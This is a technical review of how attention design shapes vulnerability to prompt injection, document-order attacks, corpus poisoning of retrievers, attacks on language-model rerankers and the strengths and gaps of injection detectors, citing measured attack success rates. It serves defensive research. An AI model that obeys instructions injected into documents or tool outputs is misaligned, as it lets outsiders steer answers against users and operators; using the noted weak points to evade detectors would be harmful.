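Under full attention, limiting how much the answer attends to a document may not be enough to block the document's influence. The document can change the hidden states of the system prompt and the user's request, and the answer can then pick up that influence by attending to those trusted positions. This is an inference from the mask, which the earlier toy model can illustrate. The starting values are again 1 for the system prompt, 0 for the user, −4 for the document and 0 for the answer, with equal attention scores and no residual connections. The table gives the answer's value after two layers.

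| Limit on attention | Causal | Full |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.75 |
| Answer cannot attend to the document | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| System, user and answer cannot attend to the document | 0.61 | 0.33 |

With causal attention, blocking the direct route removes the document's influence, because the system prompt and the request come before the document and can't attend to it. With full attention, the answer stays negative because it averages in the system and user positions, which have both fallen to −0.75 after one layer. Removing the document's influence then requires blocking those positions as well.

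Causal models can have an indirect path too, but only through text that comes after the document. In a long agent session, that text could include the user's later messages, the model's notes and the role labels between them. With full attention, the path can also run through text before the document, including the system prompt.

The designs differ in how much of this path they cover. BASIS measures attention from one position, so in a bidirectional model it could show the last token attending mostly to the instructions even though the document has already altered those instructions' states. Heads of Security has gates for all trusted positions in every layer, so in principle it could also weaken the document's effect on those states. But a gate never closes completely, and Shilov and colleagues haven't tested the design on a bidirectional model.

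There is evidence that later text can affect answers by influencing earlier states. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared multiple-choice prompts that put the background passage before the question and options with prompts that put it after them. Left-to-right models did worse with the passage last, by up to 20.1 percentage points, because the states for the options couldn't draw on it. In Dream, the gap was close to zero. The test measured comprehension, so it doesn't show that injected instructions exploit this influence.

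### When attention changes at every step

Diffusion models present a further difficulty, though this is also an inference because none of these defences has a published test on one. LLaDA recomputes attention over its prompt at every step, so a low-risk reading at the first step, when the answer is entirely blank, might not hold at the tenth.

Attention sinks that move could also distort the measurement. If one of LLaDA's sinks formed on a full stop in the minutes, the share of attention on the minutes would rise even if they contained no instruction, and a probe like the one in BASIS could wrongly flag this as an injection. Gates that reduce attention to untrusted text would also weaken that sink, with unknown effects on the answer.

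DiffusionGemma processes its prompt causally, so it is closer to the models these defences were built for. But the canvas positions produce the answer, and each attends to the prompt again at every step. The last prompt token's attention might therefore predict the model's output less well than it does in the left-to-right Gemma 4.

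## The order of documents and examples in a prompt

Reordering documents or examples can change a model's answer, even if none of them contains an instruction. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which the gap between the best order and others reached 30%.

Suppose the office assistant has three documents (the minutes of the residents' meeting, a budget and a builder's quote) and has to say what the new roof will cost. If a causal model reads them in that order, the quote's hidden states can include information from the budget, but not the other way round. If the order is reversed, the budget's hidden states can include information from the quote instead. The model can attend to all three documents when it writes the answer, but their hidden states differ between the two orders.

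### Two causes of order effects

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only the causal mask and the position encodings make a transformer's result for a word depend on where the word stands. The position encodings tell the model where each token is.

As the toy model showed, the causal mask favours early text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove what happens as layers accumulate in a simplified transformer with attention only. After t layers, the share of influence that any position j after the first has on a later state is at most

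C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the first token ends up with all the influence. If the first K tokens can all attend to each other, as in PrefixLM, the influence ends up spread over those K tokens, and each keeps a share above zero. Bidirectional attention over the prompt therefore removes this particular advantage of coming first.

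Position encodings usually favour nearby text, even without a causal mask. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from an attention score for each token of distance. If the amount is 0.01, moving a document 100 tokens further away lowers its scores by 1, which cuts its attention weights to about 37% of their previous size before softmax rescales them. The more common rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and its scores also tend to fall with distance.

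In real models, the first token doesn't have all the influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which carry each position's old state forward and so preserve recent text. When the theory included the measured strength of these connections, the average mismatch between predicted and measured influence fell by 85% across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The three forces together often produce a U-shaped curve, with more influence at the start and end of a prompt than in the middle. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy "lost in the middle".

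### When an outsider can influence the order

Order becomes a security matter when someone with a stake in the answer can influence the order. A shop might get its page to the top of the search results that an assistant reads, or a contestant might get an entry listed first when a model judges a competition. If the application shuffles the documents, an outsider can't choose their order, although the answers may still vary with it.

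The order of two responses can greatly affect which one a model judges to be better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Qwen-1.5-110B picked the better response 87.2% of the time when it came first and 75.7% when it came second. The much smaller Qwen-1.5-4B favored the second position, picking the better response 29.5% of the time when it came first and 76.6% when it came second. For Llama-3-70B, the two figures differed by only 1.5 percentage points. Someone trying to exploit the bias would therefore need to know which model was judging, or at least which position it favored.

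In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in which a malicious user reorders the worked examples in a prompt without changing their wording. The worst order cut Llama-3-8B's score to half its average or less for more than 50% of test items on one of two tasks and more than 80% on the other.

Their remedy, also called PEARL, trains a model on orders it handles poorly. The table compares PEARL with ordinary fine-tuning, using Llama-3-8B and four tasks that weren't in the training. Scores, out of 100, measure how much the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer.

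| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, worst order | PEARL, average order | PEARL, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

Adding examples raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The worst case fell partly because two examples have only 2 possible orders and four have 24, so a bad order is more likely to be among them. PEARL helped in every row, but with four examples the worst order still lowered the trained model's score by more than 23 points. Simply shuffling the examples during training raised the worst-case score with four examples only slightly, from 30.6 to 31.8.

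Models are also sensitive to the order of retrieved documents. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models five documents per question, one of which contained the answer. The models' answers varied considerably across the 120 possible orders, even among those that put the document with the answer first. The prompts were under 1,000 tokens, so the variation wasn't caused by long prompts. Their training method teaches a model to prefer the correct answer it gives in some orders over the wrong one it gives in others, and to say it doesn't know when no document has the answer. It raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on three question sets from 45.7% to 52.3%, and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 50.3%.

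#### Worst cases and ordinary use

Order has a much smaller average effect in realistic retrieval. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) first moved one relevant passage among four harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7%, depending on the relevant passage's position. They then tried several arrangements of passages returned by a real search, including one that put the most relevant passages in the positions where the model was most accurate. That arrangement scored 71.7%, against 71.0% for random shuffling, and no arrangement differed from shuffling by a statistically significant amount for any of the four models.

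Their explanation is that a good search engine ranks misleading passages highly as well as useful ones, so a favourable place helps both. Misleading passages drew the model into answering 36% to 44% of the time when they were at the start or end of the list, compared with 28% to 34% when they were in the middle.

These results are compatible with the worst-case tests. Chen, Shen and colleagues picked the worst order separately for each question, while Cuconasu and colleagues applied one rule to all questions, so gains and losses could cancel out. An outsider who can push one page up a search ranking has far less control than the attacker in the worst-case tests, and probably less effect. But the average is a poor guide to the effect on a single important question whose answer someone has a reason to influence.

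### What removing the causal mask achieves

Egressy and Stühmer (*Set-LLM*, 2025) separated the two causes of order effects by changing the attention mask and the position encodings of one model, Gemma 2B. They fine-tuned each version on multiple-choice questions and then reordered the answer options. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The last column counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order.

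| Attention over the prompt | Position encodings | Average over orders (%) | Right in every order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ordinary | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Causal | None | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| Bidirectional | Ordinary | 57.6 | 27.5 |
| Bidirectional | None | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Set-LLM's mask | Set-LLM's | 57.8 | 57.8 |

Switching to bidirectional attention barely narrowed the gap, from 31.5 points to 30.1. On three other question sets, the switch narrowed gaps of 7 to 12 points by 1 to 3 points. The model was originally causal, so one trained with bidirectional attention from the start might do better.

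Removing only the position encodings also left a large gap, because the causal mask by itself reveals the order. Removing both the encodings and the mask closed the gap completely. A model with full attention and no position encodings can't distinguish one order from another, so any position bias in a full-attention model must come through its encodings. But the model without encodings or a mask also can't distinguish the order of words within an option, and its average accuracy was the worst in the table.

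Set-LLM restores word order inside each option but not between options. Every option starts from the same position number, so if the options begin at position 6, each one's first word is number 6 and its second is number 7. The mask also stops the options from attending to each other. Without this restriction, the pair "roof urgent" and "lift optional" would look identical to the pair "roof optional" and "lift urgent", because "urgent" and "optional" share a position number and nothing would link either word to its own option.

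Egressy and Stühmer prove that, with this design, reordering the options can't change the output. In practice they had to run the model with 32-bit numbers, because rounding errors in the usual 16-bit format depend on the order of the calculations. Across five base models and four question sets, Set-LLM had higher worst-case accuracy than the ordinary fine-tuned model in all 20 comparisons and higher average accuracy in 18.

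Running the model on every order of the options and taking the majority answer also gives a consistent result without changing the model, but four options need 24 runs and five need 120.

### PINE

Set-LLM doesn't let the options attend to each other, which would be a drawback if the assistant had to compare the budget with the quote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose PINE, which lets documents attend to each other and still guarantees that their order doesn't affect the output. PINE also works on an existing causal model without further training.

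PINE first changes the mask. Attention between documents becomes bidirectional, while attention inside each document stays causal.

This mask isn't enough, because the position encodings still reflect the order in which the documents arrived. PINE therefore calculates how relevant each document is to the others, using queries and keys before the model adds any position information. The importance of document B to document A is

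Σ softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / |B|

where the sum runs over every token i in A and every token j in B, and |B| is the number of tokens in B. Dividing by length prevents long documents from scoring highly just because they have more tokens.

PINE then assigns new positions separately for each document. When tokens in the minutes attend to the other documents, PINE puts the minutes last, because a causal model has learned to attend only to earlier text. It puts the most important of the other documents next to the minutes and the least important furthest away. If the budget has a higher importance score for the minutes than the quote does, the order is quote, budget, minutes. The order may be different when tokens in the budget attend to the other documents. For tokens after the documents, including the answer, PINE uses importance scores in the same way.

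The model repeats these steps in every layer and every attention head, so the guarantee follows by induction. Before the first layer, a token's vector doesn't depend on the order of the documents. If the states entering a layer don't depend on that order, then the importance scores don't, so the new positions and the states leaving the layer don't either. The final output is the same for any order of the documents. The proof covers only documents that the application has marked as interchangeable. Moving a sentence within one of them can still change the answer.

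On RewardBench, PINE raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 76.0% to 77.4% overall, and from 78.9% to 87.6% on pairs that involved reasoning. Seven of the eight models in the main comparison improved overall, while Qwen-1.5-72B lost a point. When answering questions from retrieved documents, Llama-3-70B with PINE scored 1.2 points above its average for ordinary processing when given 10 documents, and 2.0 points below it when given 20. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing to judge two responses and about eight times as long with 20 documents, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues hadn't optimised their software.

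PINE leaves the system prompt's states fixed, because the prompt comes before the documents and its mask doesn't change. But each document can alter the states of all the others. A misleading quote can therefore affect how the model represents the budget wherever the quote appears in the list, whereas under ordinary causal attention it couldn't do so from the end. Documents can still have unequal influence even though their input order doesn't matter, because a document's wording helps determine how important it appears and so how close PINE places it. These are inferences from the design, as the tests didn't include attacks.

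### Block-Attention

*Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) instead processes each retrieved passage separately, so no passage can attend to another. Only the final block, which contains the user's question, attends to everything. As with Prompt Cache, the aim was to save time by reusing stored passages.

Separating documents removes the order effects caused by the causal mask but not those caused by position encodings. A passage's position numbers still depend on its place in the prompt, and when the software reuses a stored passage, it rotates the stored keys to match the new place. Swapping two passages therefore changes their distance from the question, which can change the answer.

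| Design | Can one document change another's states? | What sets a document's position? | Same answer in any order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal model | Only a later one | Place in the prompt | No |
| Full attention | Yes | Place in the prompt | No |
| Set-LLM | No | All start from the same number | Yes |
| PINE | Yes | Importance | Yes |
| Block-Attention | No | Place in the prompt | No |

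The model needs training to handle passages that are processed separately. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 71.3% on four question sets with ordinary attention. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when Ma and colleagues switched on Block-Attention without further training, but a model trained for both kinds of attention reached 70.0%. Prompt Cache averaged 42.6% on the same question sets, although its developers had found no significant loss in their tests. With the passages already stored, Block-Attention produced the first token after a 32,000-token prompt in 45 milliseconds, compared with 3,638 milliseconds for ordinary attention.

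Block-Attention limits the influence of a harmful passage by preventing it from altering the states of other passages, but the passage can still affect the answer through the final block. The passages also can't attend to a system prompt in a separate block, so a warning there about untrusted text wouldn't change how the model represents them. Both points are again inferences from the mask.

### Diffusion models favour text near the blank

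Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) found in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that LLaDA and Dream don't use all parts of a prompt equally well, even though both have full attention. The researchers gave each model 50 worked examples and a test question. Ten examples illustrated the rule that the question needed, such as choosing the adjective from three words, and 40 illustrated an irrelevant rule about numbers. The answer was a single token.

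When the question came at the end, LLaDA and Dream did best with the ten useful examples immediately before it, and accuracy fell steadily as those examples moved further away. Causal models often show a U-shaped curve instead, with higher accuracy when the useful text is near the start or the end. Neither LLaDA nor Dream showed a strong advantage for early text, which fits the theory that the causal mask produces that advantage.

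When Piskorz and colleagues also moved the question, the models did best with the useful examples close to it, wherever it was. The bias is therefore towards text near the blank rather than text near the end. They suspect that this bias comes from training, which gives extra weight to cases with few blanks, where neighbouring words are usually enough to fill the gap. Dream generally did better with the useful examples to the left of the blank, perhaps because it was developed from a left-to-right model.

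In an earlier test, attention in LLaDA and Dream shifted to a useful document wherever it was placed in the prompt. This evidently doesn't ensure that a model uses the document equally well in every position.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Where to Place the Query?*, that attention in these models concentrates on the examples next to the question. They kept four examples in a fixed order and moved only the question. On school mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 when they changed the examples instead. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it was 2.4 points when they moved the question and 1.4 when they changed the examples. These effects are modest, and the best position depended on the task. Putting the question last worked best for mathematics, while putting it first worked best for Sudoku.

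In the usual layout, the system prompt comes first, retrieved documents come next, and the blanks for the answer come last. A model that favours text near the blanks could therefore follow an instruction in a document over one in the system prompt. None of these experiments used conflicting instructions, and training on system prompts could offset this preference.

#### Extra blanks

A diffusion model usually needs a row of blanks for its answer before the answer's length is known. Piskorz and colleagues added blanks after the one they were scoring and had the model fill in everything in a single step. Accuracy fell by up to 23 points for the base version of LLaDA and 27 for the version trained to follow instructions. Replacing the blanks with dots lowered accuracy by only 3 and 10 points, so the blanks themselves caused most of the loss. The loss generally grew as the researchers added irrelevant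 examples, which suggests that the blanks make it harder for the model to find the useful ones. Dream was more robust, losing 6 to 8 points with about 20 blanks and about as much with dots.

Extra blanks also made LLaDA's accuracy depend less on where the useful examples stood, but mainly because accuracy became poor everywhere.

Normal generation takes many steps, and filling in the blanks over 40 steps recovered the lost accuracy, especially when the model filled in its most confident predictions first. The problem therefore matters most to operators who want answers in very few steps. Piskorz and colleagues propose a training method that shows the model the same prompt and partly blanked answer twice, with different numbers of extra blanks. It penalises wrong answers and any difference between the two sets of predictions. About 1,200 training steps made LLaDA much less sensitive to extra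 blanks and reduced its preference for nearby text. Penalising wrong answers alone didn't have this effect, so the improvement seems to come from comparing the two sets of predictions.

### Order invariance and injected instructions

Bidirectional attention removes one cause of order effects, the causal mask, which lets later documents attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Position encodings remain, along with any biases the model has learned to associate with position. DiffusionGemma processes its prompt with causal attention, so both causes are still present there.

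Removing every order effect still wouldn't stop prompt injection. An order-invariant model gives the same answer however the application arranges the minutes, the budget and the quote, but the stray line in the minutes could still make it answer in French every time. PINE and Set-LLM prevent an outsider from exploiting the order of documents, but neither makes the model treat a document's contents as data rather than instructions.

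## Encoder models that retrieve, rank and screen text

Encoders often handle untrusted text before a causal model writes the answer. Suppose a residents' association keeps ten years of documents, and a resident asks its AI assistant what the new roof will cost. A retriever searches the archive and returns perhaps a hundred passages. A reranker compares each passage with the question more carefully and keeps the best five. An injection detector screens those five, and the causal model answers using the passages that remain.

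Applications differ in which of these stages they include. The last column of the table is an inference from how each stage works.

| Stage | What it processes together | Output | What a passage can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | One passage | A vector | Its own vector |
| Encoder reranker | The question and one passage | A relevance score | Its own score, partly through the question's hidden states |
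| Language-model reranker | Instructions, question and usually several passages | A choice or a ranking | The whole ranking |
| Detector | One passage or tool output | A probability | Its own probability |

Retrievers, encoder rerankers and detectors don't write text, so an injected instruction can't make them send an email or answer in French. It can only affect whether a passage reaches the next stage. A language-model reranker, however, follows written instructions, so it is exposed to prompt injection in the ordinary sense.

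### Retrievers and early text

A dense retriever converts every document into a vector, called an embedding, before anyone asks a question. It then converts the question in the same way and returns the documents with the most similar vectors. Many retrievers are encoders with full attention, yet most of them favour documents whose relevant text comes early.

Researchers usually measure ranking quality with nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. It starts from

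DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where the sum runs over ranks 1 to 10 and relᵢ is the relevance of the document at rank i. Dividing by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes any lower.

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where the answer began in the relevant passage. The table gives nDCG@10 for some of the systems.

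| System | Type | Answer in first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching, no neural network | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| text-embedding-3-large | One vector per passage | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| bge-m3 | One vector per passage | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| bge-m3 | One vector per token | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| NV-embed-v2 | One vector per passage | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 0.94 | 0.95 |

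The two columns use different questions, but BM25's steady score suggests that the later answers weren't simply harder to find. Keeping a vector for every token reduced the bias in bge-m3, and the reranker had almost none. (The last of these systems and the one-vector-per-token version of bge-m3 ran on a smaller sample.)

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) moved only the sentence that contained the answer. Retrievers consistently scored a document lower when that sentence was no longer at the beginning. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found a similar effect in embeddings. Inserting irrelevant text at the start of a document reduced its similarity to the original embedding by up to 12.3% more than inserting it at the end. The bias persisted when they shuffled the sentences, so writers' habit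 of putting important points first can't fully explain it.

#### Where the bias comes from

Encoders have no causal mask to favour early text, so the bias must have another source. Lee and colleagues suspect truncation during training, which cuts off the ends of long texts, so the model trains more on their beginnings. Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested the influence of training data directly in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*

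The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one part could answer. Three rerankers had to agree on which part held the answer. The researchers then trained four encoders and four decoders as retrievers, using about 41,000 examples each time. There were four versions of the training data. One had every answer at the beginning, one had every answer in the middle, one had every answer at the end, and the fourth had equal numbers of each.

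All eight models came to favour the part of the document that held the answers in training. For example, when the answer was in the first 100 characters of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. When the answer began after 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively.

To summarise the bias, Yu and colleagues used a position sensitivity index,

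PSI = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

where the scores are nDCG@10 for answers in different positions. A PSI of 0 means that position makes no difference. Balanced training cut PSI by 56% to 87% across the models and tests. GPT-2-medium had the largest index after training on early answers, 0.592, and balanced training reduced it to 0.080. These reductions compare balanced training with the worst of the three skewed versions, so a developer who replaces an ordinary training set, which is usually less extreme, should expect a smaller gain.

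Yu and colleagues also removed BERT's position encodings and repeated the training. The model still found relevant passages but no longer learned to favour the beginning or the end. As in the Set-LLM experiments, a model with full attention developed a position bias only if it had position encodings. When it had them, the training data largely determined which position it favoured.

Balanced training doesn't always produce higher scores on standard tests. On FEVER, a fact-checking set in which the evidence usually comes early, models trained on early answers averaged 0.491, compared with 0.357 for those with balanced training, so a developer who chose a retriever by that score would pick the more biased one.

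#### From retrieval to the answer

The retriever's bias also affects the answering model. Yu and colleagues tested four versions of the Qwen3-0.6B retriever by giving each one's top passage for each question to the same answering model, Qwen3-8B. The PSI of the answers' accuracy was 0.448 with the most skewed retriever and 0.104 with the balanced one. When the retriever missed the right passage, Qwen3-8B did worse than it did on the same questions with no passages.

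An outsider who can add documents to a collection could benefit from such biases without writing any instructions. When this is deliberate, researchers call it corpus poisoning. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues showed that a few planted passages could appear in a retriever's results even for questions the attacker hadn't seen.

Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers also favour short documents, repeated names and exact word matches. When a document combined several of these features but lacked the answer, even the best retrievers ranked it above the document with the answer more than 90% of the time. Giving an answering model the documents the retrievers preferred lowered its performance by 34% compared with giving it no documents. The researchers built these documents to expose weaknesses, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary searches.

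Changing the retriever's attention mask wouldn't solve this problem. A retriever embeds each document separately, so with either a causal or a bidirectional mask, a planted document can't alter the embedding of a genuine one and succeeds only by scoring higher. Balanced training removes one advantage, but a document that contains an injected instruction can still be highly relevant to the question.

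### Rerankers

An encoder reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can look for the answer anywhere in the passage. This probably explains the flat scores in the table above. But rerankers can still learn to favour early text if the answers in their training passages come early, as happened in earlier work that Yu and colleagues cite.

Developers also use general language models as rerankers by giving them passages and written instructions. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct published comparison of prompt injection in bidirectional and causal models. The bidirectional models were two sizes of Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model that Google trained to follow instructions. Its encoder processes the instructions, the question and the passages together with full attention.

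#### The design

The experiments repeated and extended a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues. They covered three ways of ranking:

- In pairwise ranking, the model picks the more relevant of two passages.
- In setwise ranking, it picks the most relevant of four.
- In listwise ranking, it puts four passages in order.

Yin and colleagues used 4,096 cases for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and dataset. They first ran the model on clean passages, then injected an instruction into a passage it hadn't chosen and ran the model again. The attack succeeded if the model now chose that passage or ranked it first. The success rates include only cases in which the model gave a valid output.

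The tests used two types of injected instruction, one aimed at the model's choice and the other at its criteria for relevance. Each appeared at the front or back of the passage. There were twelve settings per model, except for Flan-T5, which had eight because it never produced a valid listwise ranking, even without an attack.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on a set of web search questions from 2019. The reported mean covers eight settings for Flan-T5 and twelve for the other models. The last three columns are comparable across models because they average the published rates for the same eight pairwise and setwise settings.

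| Model | Reported mean | Eight shared settings | Back of passage | Front of passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 3.21 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.00 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8.31 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3.28 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.48 | 56.4 | 61.6 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.81 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 43.3 |

Flan-T5 was far more resistant than the Qwen models of similar size, and the gap is wider without the listwise settings. Larger causal models were generally more vulnerable, with Qwen3-32B averaging 83.62%, but Flan-T5's rate barely changed between its two sizes.

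#### The effect on search results

Yin and colleagues also measured nDCG@10 in a full search, because a changed choice between two poor passages may not matter to a search engine user. BM25 supplied 100 passages for each question, and the language model reordered them with the setwise method. The researchers then injected instructions into every passage that human assessors had marked as irrelevant. The nDCG@10 scores under attack are averages over both instruction types and both placements.

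| System | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.51 | Not tested |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Most of the causal models did worse under attack than BM25 did alone, so an operator would have been better off without the reranker. Flan-T5's results instead improved slightly, perhaps because the added text made irrelevant passages look less relevant, though the experiment didn't test this.

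Injections at the back of a passage did significantly more damage than those at the front for 14 of the 15 models. The average difference in nDCG@10 was 0.11.

The attack was also unrealistically strong, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. A real attacker would rarely know which passages were irrelevant or be able to edit all of them.

#### Whether the encoder explains the result

Yin and colleagues think Flan-T5's bidirectional encoder probably helps it combine information from the whole prompt. They expect this to reduce recency bias, the tendency of causal models to favour instructions near the end. They also suggest that Flan-T5's original training, in which it filled in missing stretches of text, may have taught it to detect material that doesn't fit its context.

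Their placement results give only limited support to the first explanation. If recency bias were the main reason the causal models failed, moving the injection to the front of the passage should have helped them considerably. For Qwen3-0.6B, it lowered the injection's average success rate by only 3 points, to 68.5%. Flan-T5-Large was about twelve times as likely to follow an injection at the back as at the front, so its encoder didn't remove the preference for later text. But the passages average only 56 words, so moving an injection within one barely changes its distance from the end of the prompt, and a stronger test would move it much further.

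The models differ in more than their attention masks. Flan-T5 is several years older than Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and its developers used different data, a different training objective and different instruction examples. Its failure to produce a listwise ranking may mean that it follows a narrower range of instructions. A model that struggles with unfamiliar instructions may also be less likely to follow an injected one.

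Gemma-3-1B, a causal model, also had a low attack success rate. Its rate of 7.3% in the shared settings was much closer to that of Flan-T5-Large than to that of Qwen3-0.6B, which is also causal. But this isn't convincing evidence of resistance, because Gemma ranked passages poorly even without an attack, scoring 0.23 when BM25 scored 0.51. Yin and colleagues attribute the low score to invalid outputs. Flan-T5-Large scored 0.66, so poor ranking ability can't explain its resistance.

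The results therefore show that Flan-T5 is a competent reranker that these attacks rarely fooled, but they do not show that its attention mask is the reason. To test that, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in whether their attention is causal or bidirectional, then attack both. Egressy and Stühmer made a similar comparison of masks when they studied the order of answer options.

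Flan-T5's full attention lets an injected passage change the hidden states of the ranking instructions, but this didn't make injection easy. Other properties of a model can evidently matter more than whether its instructions have fixed hidden states.

An operator could use Flan-T5 for its measured resistance without knowing the cause. Without an attack, Flan-T5-XL ranked text only modestly worse than Qwen3-14B, the best model in the comparison (0.69 versus 0.75). The operator would still need to test Flan-T5 against attackers who adapt to it, because these attacks were fixed in advance.

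### Detectors

The detectors in this section are separate classifiers that examine a text before the answering model receives it, unlike the detectors in an earlier section that monitor the answering model's attention. Many of these classifiers are encoders from the BERT family, especially DeBERTa and the newer ModernBERT.

A typical encoder detector adds a special token to the start of the text. Attention lets this token draw on every word, and a small final layer converts the token's hidden state into two scores, one for harmless text and one for an injection. This wouldn't work under a causal mask, because the first token could attend only to itself.

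Bidirectional attention also suits detection because the whole text is available before the detector classifies it. Whether "send this to everyone" is suspicious may depend on the next sentence. The detector needs only one pass and doesn't generate text, so it can be small enough to run on every document.

However, many of these models can't read a long text all at once because they accept only 512 tokens at a time. Some developers specify that longer texts should be split into windows, with the highest score deciding the result, while other detectors cut the text off. An operator has to make sure that the windows cover the whole text. Even then, the detector can't use a sentence in one window to interpret a sentence in another.

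#### Performance inside agents

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors, most of them encoders, on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. Without using a language model, he ran the correct sequences of tool calls supplied with two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. He then added published injections and ran the calls again. A third test, BIPIA, used emails, tables and programming answers.

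The table compares five detectors with a general language model that saw the user's request when judging each output. The first two columns use each detector's normal threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flagged at least one harmless output. The last three columns give the percentage of injections caught when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo (%) | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo (%) | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
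|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

PIGuard scored highest on BIPIA but detected almost none of the injections in AgentDojo. It also labelled the harmless message "Password updated." as an injection with complete confidence. Horizon-Labs, with only 308 million parameters, did best on both sets of agent tasks, well ahead of a judge model with 8 billion. A specialised classifier can beat a much larger general model at detecting injections, but a detector's score on one test poorly predicted its score on another.

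PIGuard's training data explains much of this. It included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, though not the particular attacks in Liu's main test. It also included 53 of the 62 injected instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. This didn't help PIGuard detect the same instructions inside tool outputs, where it caught 52.1% of the outputs containing them and 55.8% of those containing the other nine.

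Horizon-Labs had no such overlap in the training sources that Liu checked, but its developers had trained it on injections inside documents and tool outputs. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs in the same form as their training examples.

Most detectors also missed injections that asked for a harmless, unrelated task. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught 20% or less.

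#### False alarms

Detectors have trouble with harmless text about security, because it resembles an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) evaluated seven detectors on several kinds of unfamiliar text. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The same detector flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that the researchers collected from public sources.

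Shire and Kim found no threshold for any of the three detectors they trained themselves that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 while keeping false alarms on these prompts to 10% or less. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style but left many on the prompts from public sources.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa detected prompt injections best overall, but a detector based on word counts remained competitive on one of the harder test sets.

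#### Unfamiliar kinds of injection

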